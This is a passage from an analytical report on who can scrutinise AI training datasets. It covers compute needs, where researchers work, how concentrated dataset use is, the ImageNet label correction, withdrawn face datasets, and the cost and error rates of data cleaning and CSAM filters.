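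The team measured who builds large models, what hardware people report and how often they release code. It did not count evaluations or audits, so the fall in scrutiny is a prediction from these measurements. The prediction is reasonable, but scrutiny could also increase, because researchers who cannot afford to build a large model may spend their time examining other people's. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Some of these papers only built on BERT, but others investigated how it behaved. The argument is also about scrutiny of models, and someone inspecting a dataset may never need to run one.

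The evidence that companies share less comes from a small sample. Besiroglu and colleagues took 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that introduced a new model, of which 69 came with published code. They then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(odds of releasing code) = constant − 1.52 × (share of authors from industry) + adjustments for team size and year

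The odds that a team releases its code are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it does not. Going from no industry authors to all industry authors multiplies these odds by *e* to the power −1.52, or about 0.22. About 81 percent of the all-academic teams released their code, which is odds of 4.4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.22 gives all-industry teams odds of just under 1 to 1, or a predicted chance of about 49 percent, which is 32 percentage points lower. Besiroglu and colleagues describe this in their main text as "about 32% less likely", but a fall from 81 to 49 percent makes release about 40 percent less likely.

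The data support the claim that industry teams released code less often, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Only 25 of the 94 papers lacked published code, and the regression uses them to estimate six effects at once. The standard error of 0.719 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 95 percent for the fall in the odds of releasing code. This corresponds to a fall in probability of about 2 to 62 percentage points.

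The year of publication mattered at least as much. A paper from 2021 had about eight times the odds of releasing code as one from the earliest year in the sample, so releasing code was quickly becoming more common. Developers of the best-known models have since become less open. Stanford HAI reports that about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code in 2020, but that in 2025 developers withheld it for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for four. Both sets of figures cover only code. A team can publish all its code and none of its training examples, and several leading developers now withhold even the size of their datasets.

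### Which inspections need a large computer

Many useful dataset inspections, such as reading a random sample of captions, need almost no compute. Tracing where a dataset's sources came from and checking what their licences allow is slow, but it mostly takes people who can follow links and understand terms of use.

Even searching an entire text dataset can require little computing power. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in 12 open text datasets, describes a program that labelled more than 16 terabytes of compressed records using 20 processor cores, about as many as a good workstation has. Each record can be checked separately, so a slower computer can do the same search in more time.

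Images are harder to inspect than text. To find every image that resembles a known one, an inspector usually runs all the images through a model such as CLIP and compares the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings. If one GPU can embed 1,000 images a second, four GPUs would need about 17 days to embed the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B. The inspector must first download the images, because the dataset contains only links. At 40 kilobytes each, they would fill about 234 terabytes, more than five times the size of FineWeb. Storage and download time may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the GPUs.

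The most demanding way to inspect a dataset is to test how it affects a model. A researcher who suspects that certain web pages make a model insult people can test this most directly by training one model with those pages and another without them, then comparing the two. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or three and a half days on a modern GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the FineWeb dataset, would take the same GPU about 500 years.

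| Inspection | Main requirement | Rough time on four GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read 1,000 sampled items | a reader | none needed |
| Trace sources and licences | people who understand terms of use | none needed |
| Search all the text for a pattern | a workstation and disk space | none needed |
| Embed 5.85 billion images | GPUs and about 234 terabytes of storage | 17 days |
| Train two small models (1 billion parameters) | GPUs | 2 days |
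| Train two large models (70 billion parameters) | a data centre | 250 years |

These times assume that everything works at the first attempt, which it rarely does. Even so, the compute divide rules out very little apart from retraining at full scale. A university group can run the small version of the experiment, although the result may not hold for a larger model. A group without a copy of a company's private dataset could do none of these things with it, even with unlimited compute.

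### Where the researchers work

Universities still have many people with the necessary skills. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) examined conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and found that all-academic teams wrote most of them. These teams also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, which the researchers treat as a sign of novelty. Industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers, and in 2022 they produced 25 state-of-the-art models in language and vision, compared with two from academic teams.

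New AI researchers have recently become more likely to stay in universities. Stanford HAI gives these figures for people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada:

| First job | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Industry's share of these jobs fell from 77 to 65 percent because universities hired 66 more new graduates in 2024 than in 2022, while companies hired as many as before. Stanford HAI concludes that the drop challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but twice as many graduates still went to companies as to universities.

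The move towards academia may already have ended. The Computing Research Association, whose annual survey of computing departments is the source of these figures, has since published results for 2025. They cover doctoral graduates in all of computing, not only AI, from a fixed group of 63 departments. Among graduates of US universities whose next step was known, the share going into industry fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. The share going into academia fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, academia lost much of its gain within a year.

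Some of the academic jobs may also be temporary. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients* shows that 26.9 percent of 2024 graduates with definite jobs were going to academia and 67.1 percent to industry. It lists postdoctoral posts, which usually last a few years, separately from jobs. This may explain why its academic share is so much lower than the association's. Of the graduates with academic jobs, 58.8 percent were on the tenure track, which leads to the permanent positions that best protect critics.

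Established staff also matter, because they supervise students and can take on projects lasting years. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that its fixed group of departments lost 6.6 percent of their assistant professors and 5.4 percent of their full professors in a year. Nine in ten responding departments lost at least one member of staff. These losses include people who retired or moved to another university, so they do not show how many joined companies. Departments expect to hire more assistant professors next year, but they admitted 15 percent fewer new doctoral students in computer science.

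### Public computing time

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that governments give university researchers some of the compute they lack, and think the funding should favour work that companies are unlikely to do. Their first example is research that helps people scrutinise and understand large models.

The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to supercomputers, cloud services, datasets and models. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money will pay for a shared portal, user support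 and coordination between the organisations that supply the computers. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, also gives out computing time and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current award ends in 2027. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* questions whether such schemes will reach researchers at poorer institutions.

Reviewers approved about 50 projects in the first round, but the scheme could support only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The scheme also depends partly on the companies whose dominance it might offset. Contributors include Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and IBM, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta provide access to models. This need not influence the research, but a university team investigating one of these companies might be using computing time the company donated.

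Little of the publicised work concerns training data. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) highlights deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* includes 5,000 hours of computing time for the Nobel laureate David Baker's work on proteins and a study of whether compressed language models are trustworthy. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*, run with IBM, includes a project on interpreting models that handle both pictures and text.

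Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024) describes the project closest to dataset scrutiny. Researchers at Vanderbilt and Oak Ridge planned to add invisible noise to healthcare data so that nobody could train a model on it without permission. This protects data from misuse but does not examine what an existing dataset contains. NAIRR also has a programme for data and models, but NSF says it is meant to make datasets and software work together more easily.

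None of these projects is a dataset audit. But they are a small fraction of the total, so NAIRR may have supported audits that received less publicity, and a project listed under safety could include some inspection of data. Many inspectors may also need salaries or storage rather than computing time. Tracing the licences of 1,000 sources requires a salary for several months, and searching LAION-5B's pictures requires somewhere to store them.

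## Who makes the datasets that most papers use

Downloading an existing dataset takes almost no money or effort and lets a research group compare its results with those of other groups, so few groups build their own. The institutions that make the most popular datasets therefore influence research in a way that counts of authors and their employers don't measure. For example, a university laboratory with no company ties may train and test all its models on data that Microsoft released.

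Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this influence with records from Papers With Code, a website that researchers at Facebook created to link machine-learning papers to the datasets they use. Anyone could add an entry, and a program then searched preprints for other papers that used the same dataset. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets, and Koch and colleagues collected 60,647 papers linked to them. They left out datasets that only their makers had used. They also dropped a link if the paper and the dataset had no task (a type of problem, such as face recognition or translation) in common, because the program sometimes wrongly counted a mention of a dataset as a use.

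### Twelve institutions

After this filtering, Koch and colleagues could trace 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets to an institution. They credited each dataset to the employer of the last-named author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses. A paper that tests a model on three datasets counts as three uses, so this doesn't mean that half of all papers use datasets from those twelve.

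When the team included the doubtful links, the number of uses rose to 78,289, and nine institutions were enough to cover half. In descending order, they were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Only three are companies. Koch and colleagues call the leading institutions "elite" without using a ranking, so the word has a looser meaning here than in the studies of authors.

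An institution can make the list with one very successful dataset. Only eight datasets had more than 500 uses, among them ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Princeton probably comes first because ImageNet's makers worked there in 2009, and AT&T's place is probably due in large part to MNIST. An institution that released a popular dataset long ago has little control over what researchers do now, although the categories and labels it chose still affect their work.

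### How uneven the use is

Koch and colleagues also measured how unevenly the papers on each task were spread across datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and 1 if a single dataset gets all of it:

G = (sum of the differences between every pair of datasets) ÷ (number of datasets × total uses)

Suppose a task has five datasets with 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 uses, or 100 in all. The ten pairs differ by 30, 45, 50, 50, 15, 20, 20, 5, 5 and 0, which adds up to 240. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives 0.48. With only five datasets the result can't exceed 0.8, even if one dataset has all 100 uses, so Koch and colleagues multiply by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of datasets. Here that is 5/4, which gives a corrected coefficient of 0.60.

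By 2020 the median task also had a coefficient of 0.60, so its papers were spread about as unevenly as those in this example. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration grew more slowly in language tasks, and their researchers borrowed fewer datasets from other tasks. In the median language task, about 27 percent of papers used a borrowed dataset, compared with 72 percent in the median vision task.

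The rise in concentration is better established than its level. The main analysis covers the 133 largest broad tasks, whose median coefficient across all years combined was 0.72. Including the smaller broad tasks lowers it to 0.65, and including every subtask lowers it to 0.48, though the coefficient is unreliable for very small groups. Koch and colleagues also measured Pielou evenness, on which 1 means perfectly equal use. The median was 0.69, which they describe as fairly high, and the five-dataset example would score about 0.75. The same pattern of use can therefore look concentrated on one measure and fairly even on the other, but both measures showed concentration increasing.

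Papers With Code included only 59 percent of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, but those papers received 89 percent of the citations.

### Later counts

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same website to study benchmarks, which are datasets with an agreed way of scoring models. The most-used 10 percent of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90 percent combined. In computer vision, the same was true of the top 5 percent.

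Part of this gap exists because older datasets have had longer to attract users. Among datasets with first results in 2018, it took the top 22 percent in language and the top 21 percent in vision to match the rest. Ott and colleagues also estimate that the website held only about a third of the papers that set a new record on a benchmark. They based this on 14 such papers in a sample of 365, so the true share could plausibly be between 20 and 60 percent.

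In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) collected records for 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. The top 1 percent, or 5,543 datasets, accounted for 87.3 percent of all downloads up to then and 81.7 percent of those in November 2025.

*LAND*, a 2026 review by Cohen and Marcireau, covers 423 datasets in one specialism, neuromorphic engineering, which designs sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. The Gini coefficient for new citations of these datasets reached 0.65 in 2025, its highest value so far. Cohen and Marcireau acknowledge that citations only roughly indicate use, because a paper can cite a dataset without using it.

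The Gini coefficient can put these results on one scale. If the top 10 percent of datasets get 50 percent of the use, the coefficient must be at least 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

| Study | What it counts | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koch and colleagues | uses within the median task, 2020 | 0.60 |
| Koch and colleagues | uses by the institution that made the dataset, recent years | over 0.80 |
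| Ott and colleagues | papers using language datasets | at least 0.40 |
| Ott and colleagues | papers using vision datasets | at least 0.45 |
| Cohen and Marcireau | new citations of neuromorphic datasets, 2025 | 0.65 |
| Wilson and colleagues | all downloads from Hugging Face | at least 0.86 |

The high figure for Hugging Face does not show that concentration has grown since 2020. Anyone can upload a dataset there, so the total presumably includes many tests and abandoned projects, whereas Koch and colleagues excluded datasets that only their makers had used. Downloads also don't always reflect real use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) warns that outdated automatic software keeps loading models from Hugging Face without any meaningful use, and the same could happen with datasets. The top 1 percent also contains nearly three times as many datasets as Koch and colleagues traced to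 institutions.

In all these counts, a small share of datasets gets most of the use. Neither of the 2026 studies traces the popular datasets to their makers, so the best figure for institutions is still the one from 2021.

### One audit, many papers

Concentration makes some scrutiny more efficient. In the five-dataset example, an audit of the most popular dataset would cover 55 of the 100 uses, but only 20 if all five were used equally. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration healthy, because researchers need common tests to compare their methods and well-funded institutions can afford to make them. Ott and colleagues suggest that fewer benchmarks with better quality checks might be better.

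The more papers rely on a dataset, the harder it is to change. Removing bad items can make new scores incomparable with old ones, and this affects the first group to switch the most. Koch and colleagues add that researchers get credit for a good score on a famous dataset even when a less famous one would suit the problem better.

Borrowing datasets made for other tasks also limits what an audit covers. Only 7.5 percent of the image-generation papers on Papers With Code tested their models on datasets made for image generation. A picture that is harmless in an object-recognition test may be a problem when a model learns to produce pictures like it, and an auditor thinking only of object recognition could easily miss this.

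### The ImageNet correction

Of ImageNet's 21,841 categories, 2,832 describe people. When the makers built the dataset in 2009, they left out categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many slurs were not marked and stayed in. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes a later review of these categories by a team that included two of the makers, Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei.

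Twelve graduate students read the labels and marked 1,593 as unsafe. Some were insults, and others, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation, could cause offence if misapplied. Paid online workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 labels brought a picture to mind, and the team judged 1,081 of them unsuitable for pictures. A photograph cannot show that someone is a philanthropist, for example, and the pictures for "Bahamian" were mostly of people in traditional costume. That left 158 labels. The team planned to delete the unsafe labels but at first only advised against training models on the other 1,081, so the total of 2,674 combines two different recommendations.

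ImageNet's structure made this much easier, because the team only had to judge 2,832 labels instead of looking again at the 1.18 million pictures filed under them. This shortcut isn't available for a web-scraped dataset in which every picture has its own caption.

Accounts differ on what prompted the correction. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, say it followed academic criticism and public debate, including a 2019 essay by Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. According to Yang and colleagues, the project began in September 2018, and the team stopped offering the full dataset for download in January 2019. The work therefore started before the essay appeared, but other researchers had already criticised ImageNet, and the publicity may have added pressure.

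The team announced a version that left out both groups of categories in March 2021, more than two years after it had stopped the downloads. Its website says it filtered out 2,702 categories (ImageNet, 2021), but this seems to be a mistake. The new version has 19,167 categories, which is 2,674 fewer than before, and the drop in the number of pictures also matches the 2,674 categories exactly.

The correction did not change the part of ImageNet that most researchers use, a subset of 1,000 categories from a yearly competition. Only three of those categories describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Many pictures in the other categories also include people, and the ImageNet team later released a version of the subset with blurred faces. Models scored only slightly worse with the blurred version.

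Luccioni and Crawford checked which version 65 models in a popular library of ready-trained vision models had used. Uptake of the filtered version was very low. Only one model had used it, although 20 were newer than its release. Another 24 had used the unfiltered version from 2011, which the official website no longer offered. The other 19 newer models did not necessarily ignore the correction, because some may have needed only the 1,000-category subset. At least five of the 24 must also be older than the filtered version, since only 19 other models came after it.

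Switching would not always have been difficult. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) introduced a benchmark built from 5,000 categories of the 2011 version. When the filtered version came out, the benchmark's makers found that it contained all 5,000 categories with identical pictures, so their results still held. Other groups may have kept the old version mainly because they already had a copy.

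### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Withdrawing a dataset altogether is no more reliable as a remedy. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied 946 papers that cited one of three datasets of people, or a derivative of one. They define a derivative as a dataset that reuses the pictures or adds labels to them, or a model trained on them.

The makers had withdrawn two of the three in April 2019. One was Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million pictures of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people. The other was DukeMTMC, taken from video of people on Duke University's campus. Critics had pointed out that the people shown had not given consent, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives, and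 found these uses in papers published in 2020:

| Form in which the paper used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model trained on the dataset | 0 | 26 |
| **Total** | **73** | **54** |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses in one year. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. But some of the research behind these papers probably began before the withdrawal.

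Almost all the continued use of DukeMTMC was through derivatives. One of them, a set of cropped pictures called DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses and stayed online after the original had gone. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M itself were also still available from file-sharing sites.

The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did little to discourage this. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the "research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but the dataset's website disappeared without explanation, so a researcher who found the dead link could not tell that anything was wrong. By contrast, after critics found offensive labels in Tiny Images, its makers withdrew it and asked people to delete their copies.

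Withdrawing a dataset can also make it harder to scrutinise. People who already have the data can keep using it, while later auditors may find neither the pictures nor the documentation. Peng and colleagues could find the licence for MS-Celeb-1M only in an archived copy of its website. They cite Crawford and Paglen's warning that researchers need some way to study datasets that are no longer available if systems in everyday use were built on them.

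An auditor who finds a fault in a popular dataset would also have to trace the fault through every dataset derived from it, and there is no systematic way to find them all. *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, reports at least 20 datasets built on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the third dataset in the study.

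### Data that papers do not name

Usage counts depend on researchers saying which data they used, and even published papers are often vague. Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset a paper meant in 42 of 446 cases.

Commercial use is even harder to trace. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, but the popular programming tools Keras and PyTorch include models that were trained on it and are licensed for commercial use. A company can build one of these models into a product without publishing anything. Peng and colleagues found online discussions suggesting that this is common, but they did not measure how often it happens.

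Private datasets are the most serious omission. Koch and colleagues counted a dataset only if somebody other than its makers had used it, so their figures exclude any dataset that a company keeps to itself. If a company trained a chatbot with 100 million users on a private collection of web pages and never described the collection in a paper, it would rank below a student's dataset that one other group had tried. Counts of use in papers therefore cannot show whether the data behind commercial models is more or less concentrated than the data researchers share.

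## What it costs to assemble a dataset and to clean one

In 2021 the LAION team estimated that every $5,000 it received would pay for at least a billion more image-text pairs. Paying people to look at a billion pictures for one second each would cost about $4 million. This gap is the main reason to expect very large datasets to go unchecked, but its size depends on the purpose of the check. A useful audit can cost less than the collection did, while finding out whether the people in the pictures agreed to be included could cost more than a billion dollars.

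### Three asymmetries

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M and found pornography, images of rape and racist slurs. In *Multimodal datasets*, they then describe three asymmetries between building a dataset and repairing it.

A dataset takes less effort to collect than to clean. Common Crawl publishes tools and tutorials for its archive, and free programming libraries let one computer request many files at once, so collecting is mostly an engineering problem that other people have already solved. Cleaning requires somebody to decide what counts as harmful and then find it. Birhane and colleagues cite two earlier datasets, Conceptual Captions and Wikipedia-based Image Text, whose makers ran the pictures and captions through a series of specialised programs. In Conceptual Captions, the image-only filters removed more than 65 percent of the candidates. Birhane and colleagues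 say that such filtering can cost far more than $5,000 per billion images, but they give no measured cost to compare with the LAION team's figure.

The field rewards some kinds of progress more than others, an imbalance called the asymmetry of advances. Researchers quickly adopt ideas that make models faster, smaller or more accurate, but are slow to act on ethical problems in datasets. Between 2009 and 2021, engineers cut the time to train a leading image model to under 11 minutes and shrank another to less than 4 megabytes, while ImageNet's labels for people went uncorrected for a decade. These examples compare the field's quickest successes with one slow repair, so they illustrate the claim more than they test it.

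The asymmetry of labour concerns how the work affects people. Birhane and colleagues experienced discomfort, nausea and headaches while searching LAION-400M and blurring examples for publication. They worked alone and away from their offices to avoid exposing colleagues to the pictures. They also say that other AI researchers often attack this kind of work when it appears, which discourages more of it. Their first-hand account covers only a few people, but it is consistent with the documented harm to the well-being of people who review disturbing content for a living, cited in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). An hourly wage does not capture this harm, so the costs below exclude it.

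### The price of looking at everything

The $5,000 estimate works out to 200,000 pairs per dollar. The cost is this low partly because the LAION team did not have to pay for Common Crawl's archive or OpenAI's CLIP model. The people who gave the estimate called it conservative, but they were asking for money.

The cost of cleaning needs some assumptions, and the following calculation is only illustrative. A billion seconds is about 278,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 139 people. At $15 an hour, this comes to $4.2 million, more than 800 times the cost of collecting the pictures. Other assumptions give very different totals:

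| Task, for one billion image-text pairs | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect them | the LAION team's estimate | $5,000 |
| Run one automatic detector over the pictures | 1,000 a second on a GPU that costs $2 an hour | $560 |
| Look at every picture | 1 second each, $15 an hour | $4.2 million |
| Have two people study each picture and caption | 10 seconds per person, $15 an hour | $83 million |
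| Write to somebody about permission for each picture | 5 minutes each, $15 an hour | $1.25 billion |

One second is very little time to judge a picture, and a review that short costs less than half a cent. Levi and colleagues paid professional reviewers to check 1,500 short videos against detailed rules, which cost $974, or about 65 cents per video. Videos of up to a minute take longer to review than pictures, but the comparison suggests that $4.2 million is nearer the bottom than the top of the range for careful human review.

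The automatic detector costs less to run than collecting the pairs, though it also requires downloading and storing the pictures. The gap in effort is therefore mainly between collecting the pairs and having people judge them. A large technology company could spend several million dollars on human judgement for an important dataset, but a university laboratory or a small nonprofit usually could not, and would have to rely on samples and software.

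### Why an audit costs so much less

An auditor who only wants to know how common something is can read a random sample. The number of items needed for a 95 percent confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where *p* is the true share and *e* is the margin of error. The share is unknown in advance, so the auditor assumes the worst case, which is one half. For a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0001, or about 9,600 items. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, because it hardly matters once the dataset is much larger than the sample. At ten seconds per item, reading 9,600 items takes 27 hours and costs $400, less than a tenth of the cost of collecting a billion pairs. An auditor could use them to estimate what share of the captions are in English, for example, or what share of the pictures show a person.

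A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for rare content, since one percent of a billion pictures is ten million. The auditor can instead use the *rule of three*: if a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, the rate in the whole dataset is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

The rule finds the rate of bad items above which a clean sample would be implausible. If a share *p* of the items is bad, the chance that *n* random items include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the auditor therefore has to check three million items and find none that are bad. At one second each, that takes 833 hours and costs $12,500.

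Checking 3 million items is still 333 times less work than checking all billion, but the full dataset could contain almost 1,000 bad items and still pass. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item in the sample. If the auditor misses one in five, the sample has to grow to 3.75 million.

### False alarms

Cleaning at this scale has to start with software. Suppose that a billion pictures include 1,000 bad ones, and that a filter catches 99 percent of bad pictures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Few real filters are this good, yet this one would flag about a million harmless pictures along with 990 bad ones.

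| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad pictures | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless pictures | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |

Only about one in a thousand of the filter's flags is correct, because harmless pictures outnumber bad ones by a million to one and the filter wrongly flags a small fraction of the harmless ones.

A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses a thousandth of the dataset, and this will hardly affect a large model. Nobody has to look at the pictures, but ten bad ones stay in. A developer who wants to know what was flagged must review a million pictures, which costs $125,000 at 30 seconds each. The filter greatly reduces the human work, but deleting the flagged pictures unseen is still cheaper than reviewing them.

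In 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and reported 1,098,047 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that receives such reports. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and retracted the rest. In a letter to Senator Grassley, who had asked about the reports, Amazon gave the same figures and said it had removed all the flagged material before training.

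The scanning tool compared a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file with those of known abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. That was sensible for cleaning, because the company loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless files, but it was a poor way to count abuse images and led to more than a million mistaken reports to NCMEC.

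Hash matching can find only material that somebody has already identified. To find new abuse images, an inspector needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely each image is to belong to a category. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier that approved organisations can use for free. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool, while finding about as many abusive ones. The AI company fal, an early partner, said that its reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags.

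The two figures measure different things, although this one looks far better than one in 250. The fal figure leaves out doubtful flags, and abuse images are probably much more common among the uploads that such companies check than among ordinary web pictures. A larger proportion of the same classifier's flags would be false alarms on a web-scraped dataset.

It also misses more than the invented filter does. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal caught about 61 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. At 61 percent, the billion-picture example would keep about 390 bad pictures instead of ten.

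Few people could have measured this, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI could train and test its classifier only through a partnership with NCMEC, which gave it access to restricted material from past cases. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the developers of other abuse-image classifiers do not publish comparable error rates. A university team that wanted to search a dataset for new abuse images would therefore have to trust somebody else's tool, usually without knowing how many it misses.

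Combining several detectors reduces the number of misses. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open image dataset, removed a picture if any of three detectors flagged it as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. This took out 1.19 million images, some of them harmless, on top of 1.29 million excluded by an earlier safety review of LAION's data. *MONET* then took a small set of unsuitable images, checked the 100 most similar pictures still in the dataset, and found nothing harmful. This is an efficient way to look for more of a known problem. But the pictures checked were not a random sample, so the statistical rule of three does not apply, and the result puts no limit on the number of harmful images that look different from the initial set.

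### "Scale beats noise"

Some researchers doubt that expensive cleaning is necessary. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a Google team argued that a large enough dataset can make up for its errors. The team trained a model called ALIGN on 1.8 billion image-text pairs from the same kind of source as Conceptual Captions, but left out most of the cleaning. They still removed pornographic images, as well as captions that were very short, very long, strangely worded or shared by more than ten images.

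They then trained the same type of model on Conceptual Captions and on random samples of their own data. In one test, the model had to find the right caption for a picture. Another test checked whether the most similar picture in ImageNet belonged to the same category.

| Training data | Right caption ranked first | Right category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million pairs, heavily cleaned | 18.9% | 48.7% |
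| 3 million pairs, lightly filtered | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| 6 million pairs, lightly filtered | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| 12 million pairs, lightly filtered | 23.8% | 51.4% |
| 1.8 billion pairs, lightly filtered | 55.4% | 69.3% |

The cleaned pairs gave much better results than the same number of lightly filtered pairs, but four times as many lightly filtered pairs did better still. On these tests, a cleaned pair was therefore worth between two and four lightly filtered ones. At the LAION team's price, the nine million extra pairs cost $45. Leaving aside the cost of training on more data, cleaning three million pairs would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile for somebody who cares only about these scores.

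Birhane and colleagues call this the "scale beats noise" view, and they object particularly to the word "noise". It suggests random errors, such as a photograph of an airport captioned with a file name, which correct captions elsewhere can outweigh. Harmful content often isn't random. If web pages repeatedly pair ordinary words for women with pornography, a larger sample of the web will contain more instances of that association, and the model will learn it more reliably. The table doesn't measure this, because a model can rank captions very well and still have learned the stereotype. Jia and colleagues recommend further analysis before anyone uses the model in practice, and mention harmful captions and stereotypes among the risks.

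The case for scale has since become stronger for text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, conclude that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted text from other datasets. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter. Large models even improved when they added documents with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

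Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without the filter would start to improve performance at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. Their largest sample held 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extrapolates to a dataset 24,000 times larger. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited. Like the Google team, they measured performance, so a model that predicted text better because it had learned from leaked medical records would have counted as an improvement.

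### What companies pay to clean

Compute is currently limited for everyone, and developers put a lot of work into their data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a language-model developer processed 245 billion raw web pages. The developer wrote its own text-extraction software, because the usual programs often damage mathematics and code, and then sorted the pages by subject. Common rules for removing low-quality pages would have thrown out 80 to 88 percent of the text on science, mathematics and programming, or about 1.8 trillion tokens, so the developer designed separate rules for each subject and trained its own classifiers to judge quality.

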